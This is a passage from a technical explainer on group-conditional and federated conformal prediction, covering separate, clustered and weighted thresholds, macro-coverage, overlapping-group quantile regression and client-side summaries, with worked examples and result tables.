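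Hullman argues that some versions of conformal prediction provide coverage for each class or group, and that only the simplest version is limited to marginal coverage. This is a reply to some sceptics who dismiss the method as unreliable for subsets of patients. Their criticism applies to a pooled threshold, but not to conformal prediction as a whole.

A general theorem about conformal prediction supports her reply. Tibshirani and colleagues give a new proof of the known result that any method guaranteeing marginal coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction, with some choice of score. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in every group of a complete partition also guarantees 90% coverage on average, so if its guarantee holds for all exchangeable data, it is a conformal method too.

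## What does a separate threshold for each group or client fix, and what does it cost?

Group-wise calibration gives each named group its own threshold, computed from that group's scores alone. In the two-group example with unlimited data, the thresholds are 1.645 for group A and 4.935 for group B, and both groups get exactly 90% coverage.

Separate thresholds also make the intervals slightly narrower on average. The pooled threshold gives every patient a half-width of 2.37, while the separate thresholds average 0.8 × 1.645 + 0.2 × 4.935 ≈ 2.30. The effect depends on the target coverage. At 95%, the average half-width falls from 3.47 to 2.74, but at 50% it would rise from 0.79 to 0.94.

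### Why the guarantee holds inside each group

Group-wise calibration is also called Mondrian conformal prediction. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains the name: the method divides the data into groups that do not overlap, like the rectangles in Piet Mondrian's paintings. (Overlapping groups need other methods, because one patient could then have several thresholds.)

If group g has n_g calibration points, its threshold is the k_g-th smallest of their scores, where k_g = ⌈(1 − α)(n_g + 1)⌉.

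If the test point belongs to group g, its score is exchangeable with the group's n_g calibration scores, so the usual rank argument applies within the group. Without ties, coverage in the group is k_g/(n_g + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The calculation doesn't use the other groups' scores, so this coverage doesn't depend on how much the groups differ or whether the deployment mix changes.

When the groups are the true labels, the test point's group is unknown, but the method still works. It compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that class, so "wolf" enters the set if its score is at or below the wolf threshold. Whether the set contains the true label depends only on that label's comparison. Separate thresholds can be useful here because coverage under a pooled threshold can vary widely between classes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding,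 Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports that on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a pooled threshold covered 89.8% of images overall, but 50.8% of water jugs and 99.2% of flamingos.

### How many calibration points each group needs

Each group now needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration points of its own to get a finite threshold. That is 9 points at a 90% target, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. In classification with a separate threshold for each class, a class with fewer points appears in every prediction set.

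Meeting the minimum does not make a threshold reliable. The coverage that one calibration sample gives still follows a Beta distribution, which is wide when the group is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace this distribution to the order of uniform random numbers:

1. Let F be the distribution function of the group's scores, and assume it is continuous. Given the calibration sample, coverage is F(T), where T is the threshold.
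2. Applying F to each of the n calibration scores gives n independent numbers that are uniform between 0 and 1. Because T is the k-th smallest score, F(T) is the k-th smallest of these numbers.
3. The k-th smallest is at most t exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most t. This has probability Σ C(n, j) tʲ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
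4. Differentiating with respect to t leaves a density proportional to tᵏ⁻¹(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its variance is again about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). Statisticians knew this law in the 1940s from work on tolerance regions, which Vovk describes as a special case of conformal prediction. The table applies the law to a 90% target.

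| Calibration points in the group | Rank used | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 13.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 10.7% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 1.8% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | practically zero |

With many small groups, some will almost certainly have low coverage by chance. If 1,000 classes had ten calibration points each, separate thresholds would leave about 107 of them with coverage below 80%, even though the guarantee holds for every class.

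A separate threshold replaces a systematic error with a random one. For group B, with 200 calibration points, this is clearly worthwhile, because a shortfall of 33 percentage points becomes random variation of about 2 percentage points around the target. The choice is harder when the pooled threshold misses a group's target only slightly. The two errors are about equal when n + 2 = α(1 − α)/e², where n is the group's number of calibration points and e is the pooled error. At a 90% target, a pooled error of 3.3 percentage points gives an n of about 80. With fewer calibration points, the group's own threshold will typically miss the target by more than the pooled one does.

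### A survey with small groups

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* reports a case where separate thresholds seemed to make matters worse. The data are 4,591 Americans' answers, on a five-point scale, to a Pew survey question about the likely impact of AI. The 12 groups, defined by race and education, had between 32 and 355 calibration respondents each.

For each of 100 random splits, the study measured the gap in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups, using survey weights to represent the US adult population. With the most accurate model, the gap averaged 13.5 points with a pooled threshold and 14.7 points with separate ones. Separate thresholds also increased the average prediction set from 3.240 to 3.275 answers. The study concludes that group-wise calibration is not a dependable way to improve fairness in such data.

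But a gap measured in a single split is very noisy. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) describes measured coverage as a binomial variable whose success rate is Beta-distributed, so errors from the test sample add to those from the calibration sample. For a group with 32 calibration and 32 test respondents, the combined standard deviation is about 7 points. Even if true coverage were equal in all 12 groups, test noise alone would produce an average gap of about 12 points, according to a rough calculation from the group sizes.

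Averaging each group's coverage over the 100 splits removes much of this noise, and separate thresholds then do better. With separate thresholds, the group averages ranged from 89.7% to 93.5%, compared with 86.7% to 92.3% for the pooled threshold. Black college graduates, who had the lowest pooled coverage, rose to 92.5%. Separate thresholds therefore roughly met their guarantee of bringing each group's average coverage up to the target, but they did not make coverage more even in any one split. Black college graduates had only 45 calibration respondents, and by the rule above, a group with a 3.3-point shortfall needs about 80 to justify a separate threshold.

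The study also tried a compromise that moves each group's threshold towards the pooled one:

threshold = w × (group's own) + (1 − w) × (pooled), where w = n_g/(n_g + 50).

A group with 50 calibration points thus gets the midpoint between the two thresholds. The average gap was 13.3 points, about the same as with the pooled threshold, and the group averages ranged from 89.5% to 92.9%. The blended threshold has no coverage guarantee for individual groups. Overall, it misses at most 20% of answers at a 90% target, because any score above it is also above the lower of the two original thresholds, each of which misses at most 10% overall.

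### Sharing a threshold between similar classes

Classes with similar scores need similar thresholds, so they can share calibration data at little cost. Clustered conformal prediction, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, finds such classes in four steps:

1. Split the calibration data at random into two parts.
2. From the first part, compute several quantiles of each class's scores, from the median up to the 90% point.
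3. Group classes with similar quantiles, using k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of k centres. Classes with too few points for this go into a separate "null" cluster.
4. From the second part, compute one threshold for each cluster. Classes in the null cluster get the pooled threshold.

The method guarantees 1 − α coverage for each cluster, averaged over its classes. For a single class outside the null cluster, it guarantees only 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest Kolmogorov distance between the score distributions of two classes in the same cluster. In practice, ε is unknown. Classes in the null cluster have no guarantee of their own.

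The table shows ImageNet results at a 90% coverage target, with 1 minus the label's probability as the score. The "class gap" is the average absolute difference between each class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

| Average calibration images per class | Pooled: class gap, labels per set | Separate: class gap, labels per set | Clustered: class gap, labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.7, 354.4 | 4.9, 2.5 |
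| 20 | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.4, 23.0 | 3.9, 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3, 1.9 | 3.4, 5.1 | 3.1, 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2, 1.9 | 2.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.7 |

With an average of ten images per class, separate thresholds produced sets of 354 labels, because every set included all the classes with fewer than nine images. Those classes have 100% coverage, which counts as a 10-point gap from the 90% target, so part of the 7.7-point class gap is over-coverage. With 75 images per class, separate thresholds matched clustered thresholds on the class gap but still produced larger sets.

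Clustering helped less where class sizes were very uneven. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in 663 families, with an average of 75 images per class, the class gap was 7.0 points for the pooled threshold, 5.3 for clustering and 4.8 for separate thresholds. But separate thresholds produced 55 labels per set, compared with 3.8 for clustering.

Ding and colleagues recommend, based on these experiments, a pooled threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten calibration examples and clustering when classes average 20 to 75 examples. Separate thresholds become a good choice once even the rarest class has about 100. They stress that these boundaries depend on the data and the score.

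One can also group classes by a known hierarchy, such as the biological family of a species. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) concludes that clustering by scores works better for conformal prediction, while a hierarchy is more informative about the problem itself.

### Guaranteeing an average over classes

When many classes are too rare even for clustering, a weaker guarantee may be the realistic option. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) introduced macro-coverage, the plain average of the coverage of all classes:

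macro-coverage = (1/K) × Σ P(set contains the truth, given class y), summed over the K classes.

Macro-coverage counts a rare orchid as much as a dandelion, whereas marginal coverage weights each class by how common it is. The methods in that paper improve macro-coverage but guarantee only marginal coverage. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, give a method that guarantees macro-coverage. They use the same calculation as for a known deployment mix, but replace the deployment shares with weights the user chooses, such as 1/K for every class. This calculation can fall short of its target by at most the largest ratio of a class's weight to its number of calibration points, so they first raise the target by that amount to guarantee the full 1 − α.

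The method needs only one correction, whereas separate thresholds need one for every class. As with a known mix, the threshold becomes infinite if classes without calibration data have too much weight. The user can avoid this by lowering those classes' weights after seeing how many examples each class has, as long as the choice of weights does not depend on the scores.

The choice of score also affects how large the sets must be to reach a given macro-coverage. Every added label enlarges a set by one, but adding label y for input x raises macro-coverage in proportion to p(y given x)/p(y), where p(y) is the label's overall frequency. The smallest sets with a given macro-coverage therefore contain the labels with the highest ratios. In practice, the score is minus the model's probability for the label, divided by the label's frequency in the training data. This favours rare labels over common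 ones with the same predicted probability.

In Pl@ntNet, a set of plant photographs cut down to 330 species, the most common species had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues set a target of 95% macro-coverage. Separate thresholds reached 99.2% but returned an average of 263 of the 330 labels. The new method returned an average of 9.2 labels with the ordinary score and 4.4 with the adjusted one. On an iNaturalist dataset with 857 classes, separate thresholds returned an average of 827 labels, compared with 19.6 for the new method with the adjusted score.

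However, no individual class has a coverage guarantee. In the two-group example, equal weights have the same effect as calibrating for a 50/50 mix, which leaves group B with 80% coverage. With 330 species and a 95% target, 16 species could have no coverage. A user can reduce this risk for chosen classes by giving them more weight. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the 33 rarest species ten times the weight of the others, weighted average coverage was 65.6% with an ordinary pooled threshold and 90.1% with their method.

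### Borrowing scores from other clients

A small hospital may have too few patients to calibrate a reliable threshold, while other hospitals have thousands. The small hospital can reweight the others' scores and use them if the hospitals differ only in the kinds of patients they see. This is called covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs differs between clients but the distribution of outcomes for a given input is the same.

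The weight of a score is a density ratio, which says how much more common its input is at the target client than in the calibration data. Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity*, define it as

λ(x) = (density of x at the target client)/(average density of x over all clients' calibration data).

If patients over 80 are three times as common at the target hospital as in the combined data, their scores count three times. For a test input x, the score of calibration point i gets weight λ(xᵢ)/(λ(x) + Σλ(xⱼ)), and an infinite score gets the remaining weight. The threshold is again the weighted 1 − α quantile. When the ratios λ are known and do not vary too much, coverage for most calibration samples differs from the target by an amount of order 1/√N, where N is the total number of calibration points. Computing the exactly correct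 weights would require a sum over all N! orderings of the data.

*Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method for cases where clients differ in how common each label is, but images with the same label look alike at every client. The method can then estimate the ratios by counting labels. Its error bound grows with every client that has fewer than 12 log N calibration points (about 83 when N is 1,000), so including many tiny clients can weaken the guarantee.

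These methods need repeated communication to find a weighted quantile across clients. *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2023) uses a quantile of quantiles, which needs less communication. Each client sends only the ℓ-th smallest of its scores, and the server takes the k-th smallest of the values it receives. If all scores come independently from one continuous distribution, coverage depends only on ℓ, k and the numbers of clients and points, so the server can choose ℓ and k in advance. For example, if three clients with ten scores each send their largest score and the server takes the middle one, coverage is 92.2%.

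This calculation fails when the clients' scores differ. Suppose four large hospitals resemble hospital A and a fifth resembles hospital B. Each sends its own 90% threshold, so the server receives 1.645 four times and 4.935 once. If the server uses the middle value, 1.645, coverage falls to about 42% in the fifth hospital and 80% overall, which is worse than with pooled scores. Humbert and colleagues bound the loss of coverage in such cases, but their bound depends on the score distributions, which are unknown.

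*Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* combines density ratios with the quantile of quantiles. For a chosen target client, the method works as follows:

1. For each other client, train a classifier to tell the target's inputs from that client's inputs. If it gives input x a probability g of coming from the target, the estimated density ratio is g/(1 − g).
2. Each client weights its scores by these ratios and computes a weighted quantile at level 1 − β.
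3. Each client also computes its effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). If half of 100 points have weight 0.2 and half have 1.8, this is 61.
4. The server takes a quantile of the clients' values at level 1 − τ, giving each client a weight proportional to its effective sample size.
5. To choose β and τ, the server simulates each client's coverage from a Beta distribution with the effective sample size in place of n. It picks the pair whose average coverage is lowest while still at least 1 − α.

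Using the Beta distribution is justified only in the limit of large samples and exact density ratios. The experiments used nine datasets and 11 clients with 100 calibration points each, at a 90% coverage target. The "typical error" in the table is the average absolute difference between 90% and the coverage obtained with a calibration sample, averaged over the nine datasets.

| Method | Lowest and highest average coverage | Typical error |
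|---|---|---|
| Target client's own data only | 89.2%, 89.8% | 2.6 points |
| Quantile of quantiles, unweighted | 84.2%, 90.2% | 2.5 points |
| Density ratios, method of Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues | 85.2%, 92.3% | 2.5 points |
| Density ratios with quantile of quantiles | 90.3%, 92.0% | 2.1 points |

The combined method was the only one of the four to reach 90% coverage on every dataset. But compared with using local data alone, adding scores from ten other clients reduced the typical error by only half a percentage point and made the prediction sets slightly larger on all nine datasets. A client with 100 data points of its own gains little from other clients' scores, so the case for using them is stronger when local data are scarcer.

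Density ratios also cannot correct for differences that don't show up in the inputs. Suppose hospitals A and B see the same kinds of patients, but blood pressure varies more at hospital B for a reason missing from the records. Every density ratio is then 1, so weighting the combined scores is the same as pooling them, and hospital B's coverage would again be about 57%.

A client with only a few labelled cases can also use some of them to adapt the model. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* tested this in simulations with 20 groups of 21 points and a 90% coverage target. When the test group had 20 labelled points, using half of them to adapt the model made the intervals 49% narrower on average than using all of them for calibration. Coverage was about 89% either way.

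### Changing the score instead

A better score can reduce the need for separate thresholds by making the groups' score distributions more alike. One such score divides each residual by σ(x), the estimated size of the error at x. In the two-group example, if σ(x) is correctly estimated as 1 for group A and 3 for group B, both groups have the same score distribution. A single pooled threshold of 1.645 then gives half-widths of 1.645 for group A and 4.935 for group B, the same as separate thresholds do.

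This approach uses the data more efficiently. With all 1,000 calibration points, the standard deviation of group B's coverage is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 when its threshold is calibrated only on its own 200. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) shows more generally that if the score is pivotal, meaning that its distribution is the same for every input, a pooled threshold is valid for every group defined by the inputs, including groups nobody has named.

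The drawback is that group coverage now depends on the estimate of σ(x). If the estimate is wrong by the same factor for everyone, calibrating the threshold cancels the error. Errors that differ between groups do affect coverage, as the example shows when σ is correct for group A.

| Estimated σ for group B (true value 3) | Pooled threshold | Coverage in group A | Coverage in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
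| 1 (no scaling) | 2.37 | 98.2% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 1.82 | 93.1% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 1.645 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 4.5 | 1.55 | 88.0% | 98.0% |

Even a poor estimate can therefore help, but only overall coverage remains guaranteed. Good estimates matter most in noisy regions of the data, but they may be hardest to get there because those regions are often also sparse.

Scaling by the correct spread may not be enough either, because the groups' distributions can differ in shape. Suppose group B's scaled residuals have the same standard deviation as group A's but follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. With a pooled threshold, both groups get about 90% coverage at a 90% target. At a 99% target, group B gets only 97.8%, so its miss rate is 2.2%, more than twice the permitted 1%.

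In classification, too, the score affects how evenly a pooled threshold covers the classes. In the ImageNet experiments with 75 images per class, Ding and colleagues also tried a score that adds up the model's probabilities from its top label down to the candidate. This score cut the class gap from 5.2 to 2.6 points but increased the set size from 1.9 to 25.7 labels. A version that penalises long lists gave a gap of 3.0 points and sets of 5.1 labels.

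Separate thresholds can also use a scaled score. Each group then keeps its coverage guarantee even if σ(x) is wrong, and a good estimate of σ(x) still adapts the intervals to individual patients within the group. A good estimate also brings the groups' thresholds closer together, so sharing a threshold with other groups shifts a small group's coverage less.

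## How can overlapping groups be covered at once, even when clients keep their data?

Setting a separate threshold for each group works only if everyone belongs to exactly one group. A 70-year-old woman treated at hospital B belongs to at least three, defined by age, sex and hospital, and each has its own threshold.

Calibrating every combination of groups separately soon requires too much data. With ten yes-or-no attributes, 15,000 calibration points would leave an average of only about 15 per combination.

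Barber and colleagues assign each person the largest threshold of any group that person belongs to. This ensures at least 90% coverage in every group, but coverage can end up well above the target.

Suppose half of all patients are over 65 and, independently of age, half attend hospital B. Residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 1, except among older patients at hospital B, where it is 3. With unlimited data, the threshold for 90% coverage is 3.85 for older patients as a whole and for hospital B as a whole, and 1.645 for younger patients and for hospital A.

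| Patients (a quarter each) | Standard deviation | Largest threshold | Coverage | Sum of group terms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, hospital A | 1 | 1.645 | 90.0% | 1.31 | 80.9% |
| Older, hospital A | 1 | 3.85 | 99.99% | 2.61 | 99.1% |
| Younger, hospital B | 1 | 3.85 | 99.99% | 2.61 | 99.1% |
| Older, hospital B | 3 | 3.85 | 80.0% | 3.92 | 80.9% |

The largest-threshold rule covers 95% of younger patients and 95% of hospital A's patients. The method in the last two columns covers exactly 90% of patients in each age group and each hospital, and its intervals are about a fifth narrower on average.

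### A threshold built from group terms

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, make the threshold a sum:

threshold for x = Σ β_G, added over all groups G that contain x.

In the example, the terms are 1.31 for everyone, another 1.31 for patients over 65 and another 1.31 for patients at hospital B. The number of terms grows with the number of groups, not the number of combinations.

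Gibbs and colleagues find the terms by quantile regression, which estimates a quantile of an outcome in the way that ordinary regression estimates its average. It minimises the pinball loss. For a threshold θ and a score s, the loss is

(1 − α)(s − θ) if s ≥ θ, and α(θ − s) if s < θ.

At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 when the threshold is one unit below the score, but only 0.1 when it is one unit above. If we raise a single threshold by a tiny amount ε, the loss rises by αε for each score below it and falls by (1 − α)ε for each score above it. These changes balance when a share α of the scores lies above the threshold, so the loss is lowest at the 1 − α quantile.

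The regression also includes the test point, whose true answer is unknown, so the method tries each candidate answer y in turn:

1. Compute the candidate's score S = s(x, y).
2. Add S to the n calibration scores and find the terms β_G with the lowest total pinball loss over all n + 1 scores.
3. Put y in the prediction set if S is at or below the fitted threshold for x.

If the only group is the one containing everyone, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the method does not need a refit for every candidate, which would be slow. They use a version of the prediction set that differs only in borderline cases and accepts exactly the scores up to a cut-off, which they find by updating a single fit.

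### Why every group reaches the target

The proof combines the balance condition for the pinball loss with exchangeability:

1. Fill in the true answer for the test point. The regression then uses n + 1 exchangeable points.
2. Changing β_G by a tiny amount moves the threshold for members of G and for nobody else. At the minimum, the gains and losses among these members must balance, so a share 1 − α of them have scores below their thresholds. This assumes that no score lies exactly on its threshold.
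3. The same condition holds for every term at once, and therefore for every group, however much the groups overlap.
4. The regression treats all n + 1 points alike. A test point from G is therefore equally likely to be any of the group's members, so its set covers the truth with probability 1 − α.

In practice, a fit with d terms usually passes exactly through d of the scores. Counting those as covered can only raise coverage. If there are K groups and group G has population share P(G), then

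1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + K/((n + 1)P(G)),

where the upper limit requires continuous scores. With 20 groups and 1,000 calibration points, a group with a fifth of the population could have up to 10 points too much coverage. With 10,000 calibration points, the limit is one point. Deciding borderline cases at random gives exactly 1 − α.

The guarantee applies only to the groups the user names. In the table, older patients at hospital B have 80.9% coverage, even though older patients overall and patients at hospital B overall each have 90%. The user can correct this by adding older patients at hospital B as another group.

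Overall coverage can fall short even when every named group meets its target, unless the whole population is also named as a group. For example, when two groups of equal size share half their members, coverage might be 100% in the shared half and 80% in the rest of each group. Each group then has 90% coverage, but coverage across the two combined is only 86.7%.

The terms can also be numerical features of the input. Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in American communities, using 650 communities for calibration and the population shares of four racial groups as terms. A single threshold reached the 90% target on average, but not when they weighted communities by these shares. Their method reached the target under each of these weightings. It also improved coverage in the communities with the highest share of each racial group, although they had not defined those communities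 as groups.

### One regression for all test points

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) had already used a sum of group terms, but fitted it only once, to the calibration data alone, and used the resulting formula to set the threshold for every later test point. In a simulation with ten yes-or-no attributes, 20 overlapping groups and 15,000 calibration points, coverage was almost exactly 90% in every group, while the largest-threshold rule gave too much coverage in nearly all of them. The results were similar for income predictions from US census data, with groups defined by race and sex.

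Leaving the test point out of the regression has the same effect as dropping the "+ 1" from the ordinary rank, and it matters when there are few calibration points per term. In a group of 11 calibration points that overlaps with no other group, average coverage is 83.3% without the test point and 91.7% with it.

Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), analyses how well the single regression works for the calibration sample actually drawn, not just on average over samples. With d groups, and ignoring smaller terms, coverage is very likely to satisfy

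coverage in G ≥ 1 − α − c√(α d log n/(n P(G)))

for every group at once, where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. No assumption about the data's distribution is necessary beyond independent draws. Apart from the logarithm, the error shrinks as fast as a known lower bound for thresholds of this kind allows.

The single regression still tends to give too little coverage. Duchi finds that this bias appears to grow like √(d/n), while the error of the method that includes the test point grows only like d/n. For one threshold, the "+ 1" in the rank removes the bias, but nobody has found an equally simple correction for a sum of terms.

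Speed may matter more than this bias when calibration data are plentiful. Duchi compared both methods on CIFAR-100, with 10,000 calibration images and ten terms based on image features. Both had coverage near 90% on various slices, each containing a fifth of the test images. Overall coverage was slightly below the target for the single regression and slightly above it for the full method, but the single regression was about 8,000 times faster.

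### Stricter guarantees and vaguer groups

Jung and colleagues also propose a stronger requirement, multivalid coverage. Coverage must be 90% in each group and also among members of the group who receive the same threshold. This excludes choosing at random between full and empty sets. It would also exclude the sum of terms in the example, because patients with a threshold of 2.61 have 99% coverage and the rest have 81%.

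Their algorithm searches for a group and a threshold value where coverage is far from the target, shifts the threshold for the people in that group with that value, and repeats. On the Californian census data, it took about 11 shifts on average. In the simulation, coverage in each group was within about one percentage point of the target, slightly less accurate than with the plain regression.

*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) applies multivalid coverage to text from language models. The method treats each output as a list of claims and removes doubtful ones so that all the remaining claims are correct with probability 1 − α. This probability must hold within each of several overlapping groups of outputs, not just across all outputs.

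Some groups depend on the true label, which is unknown at prediction time. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* extends the single regression to such groups by letting the threshold depend on the candidate label as well as the input. It also allows partial membership, so when the records do not show whether a person belongs to a group, the regression can use an estimated probability, such as 0.7, instead of the usual 0 or 1.

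One test of the method used online comments in 16 overlapping groups, defined by eight demographic attributes and by whether the comment was toxic. The method had the smallest average coverage error of the methods compared when each group had more than about 500 calibration comments. With 250 per group, a separate threshold for each label did better. In a second test, the groups were 31 US states, and the model predicted incomes without knowing the state. The method again had the smallest average coverage error, but the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered states grew as the number of states increased.

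### When clients keep their data

All these methods assume that one party holds the scores and that calibration and test points come from the same distribution. Wen and colleagues adapt the regression of Gibbs and colleagues to clients that each supply a fixed number of calibration points. The test point comes from client k with a known probability π_k, which can differ from that client's share of the calibration data. The regression minimises

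Σ_k π_k/(n_k + 1) × (pinball loss of client k's n_k scores + pinball loss of the test score).

Each client's total weight is therefore π_k, however many points it supplies, much as in reweighting for a known mix.

Under the balance condition, covered points now make up a share 1 − α of the total weight in every group. The proof then uses partial exchangeability to relate the test point to its own client's calibration points. The published proof has a gap at this step because it treats the test score as interchangeable with its client's other scores, even though the test score has the combined weight of one point from each client. If groups do not overlap, the guarantee still holds because the extra weight can only raise the threshold. If groups overlap, the proof does not rule out coverage below 1 − α, though any shortfall should be small when every client has many points.

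Running this regression centrally would require every client to send every score together with its group memberships. To avoid that, Wen and colleagues send summaries:

1. Cut the overlapping groups into disjoint cells, so that everyone in a cell belongs to exactly the same groups.
2. Each client sorts its scores by cell and merges neighbouring scores in each cell into clusters. It sends only the mean and the total weight of each cluster.
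3. The server merges the clients' summaries for each cell and runs the regression on the cluster means.

A single summary of all scores would lose the group memberships, and one summary per group would count people who belong to several groups more than once. Cells avoid both problems, but in the worst case their number doubles with every added group.

The clustering method, T-Digest, has a compression parameter δ, and each summary keeps roughly δ/2 to δ clusters if there are enough scores. To decide where a cluster ends, it converts a score's position q in the distribution, from 0 to 1, to the scale

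r(q) = (δ/2π) × arcsin(2q − 1),

and lets each cluster span at most one unit. This makes clusters small at the extremes and largest around the median, where one can hold at most a share sin(π/δ) of the weight. At any threshold, only the cluster that straddles it can be on the wrong side. The share of scores at or below the threshold is therefore wrong by at most sin(π/δ), and the guarantee becomes

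coverage in G ≥ 1 − α − sin(π/δ).

The possible loss is 12.5 percentage points at δ = 25, 1.3 points at δ = 250 and 0.13 points at δ = 2,500. Actual losses should usually be smaller, because clusters near the 90% point of a cell's scores can hold only about 60% as much as clusters at the median, and a threshold that cuts through a cluster misplaces only part of it.

Wen and colleagues give no formal privacy guarantee. The summaries reveal how many people each client has in each cell and roughly how their scores are distributed. If a cell contains only one patient, the cluster mean is that patient's exact score.

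### Results on images

The first table shows average coverage over 50 repetitions of the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, which used five clients and 5,000 calibration images. Each group has a set of four labels and contains the images for which the model predicted any of them. Neighbouring groups share two labels, so the four groups form only five cells.

| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Overall |
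|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold | 87.9% | 85.5% | 90.6% | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| Regression without client weights | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Client weights, all scores | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| Client weights, δ = 250 | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Client weights, δ = 25 | 89.6% | 88.7% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 91.1% |

The summaries with δ = 250 did as well as the full data and made each prediction about 20 times faster than the unweighted regression on all scores. With δ = 25, predictions were 34 times faster, but group 2's coverage fell 1.3 points short, far less than the 12.5 points the theorem allows.

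Coverage improved here with little change in set size. The average set in group 2 grew from 0.90 labels under the pooled threshold to 0.98, and in group 4 it shrank from 0.95 to 0.92. Averages below one mean some sets were empty, which can happen when a model's top label is right more often than the target requires.

PathMNIST, a set of small images of nine tissue types, was a harder test of the compression. Five clients again held different classes, and the predicted labels formed five overlapping groups.

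| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Client weights, δ = 250 | 91.3% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| Client weights, δ = 25 | 89.1% | 89.0% | 88.0% | 89.5% | 85.3% | 87.6% |

With δ = 25, every group missed the target, and group 5 had lower coverage than with the pooled threshold. Heavy compression can therefore cancel the benefit of the group terms.

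Wen and colleagues also ran a larger test on ImageNet, with 50 clients and 40,000 calibration images. They named ten groups by subject and five by how close the model's top two probabilities were. With δ = 250, the worst-covered group had between 90.6% and 90.8% coverage, depending on the score. Naming both kinds of group could make the sets much larger. With 1 minus the label's probability as the score, they averaged about 1.7 labels when only the subject groups were named and 9.6 when both kinds were.

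### Are the client weights necessary?

Wen and colleagues write that the regression without client weights "would fail to guarantee" coverage in each group, because the pooled points are not independent draws from the deployment mix. Coverage can still be high enough without that guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the unweighted regression covered every group 90.1% or 90.2% of the time.

The likely reason is that the calibration and deployment mixes were nearly the same. Every client had a probability of one fifth. Wen and colleagues do not state how many images each client held, but about 1,000 is a reasonable guess, because CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class and every client had two classes. If so, all calibration scores have almost the same weight, and the weighted and unweighted regressions differ mainly in the weight of the test score, which is five times as large in the weighted version.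 In a group of 2,000 images, this should raise coverage by about 0.2 points, and the measured increases were 0.2 to 0.4 points. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore weak evidence of whether the weights are useful.

In a simulation in the same paper, the calibration and test mixes did differ: one of four clients supplied half of the 1,999 calibration points, but a test point had only a one-in-four chance of coming from that client. Wen and colleagues still report that the unweighted regression had coverage near the target in all four groups, which were overlapping ranges of the input. The clients differed mainly in which inputs were common, and the groups captured much of that difference. The clients' noise levels also differed, but mostly by less than the noise they shared. Changing the clients' weights therefore had little effect on the scores within a group.

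The weights matter when clients' scores differ within the named groups. In the earlier example, two hospitals supply 800 and 200 calibration patients. If the named groups are men and women, equally common at both hospitals, the unweighted regression gives everyone roughly the pooled threshold. When half of future patients come from each hospital, coverage is then only 77.7% for both men and women, as with ordinary pooling. Client weights restore coverage to 90% for both sexes, but hospital B's patients still get only 80%. Naming the hospitals as groups would correct that too.

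### Limiting the gap between groups

*FedCF* lets clients keep their data and limits the difference in coverage between groups instead of guaranteeing each group a fixed level. The user chooses a favourable label, such as "loan approved", and a maximum gap c. Under one possible definition of fairness, the gap is the difference between groups in how often prediction sets contain the favourable label for people whose true label it is.

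The algorithm searches upward from the pooled threshold for the lowest threshold for the favourable label that keeps the gap within c. Because the threshold never drops below the pooled one, the overall guarantee still holds. However, more sets contain the favourable label, including sets for people to whom it does not apply. If the threshold is high enough, every set contains the label, which closes the gap but makes the label uninformative.

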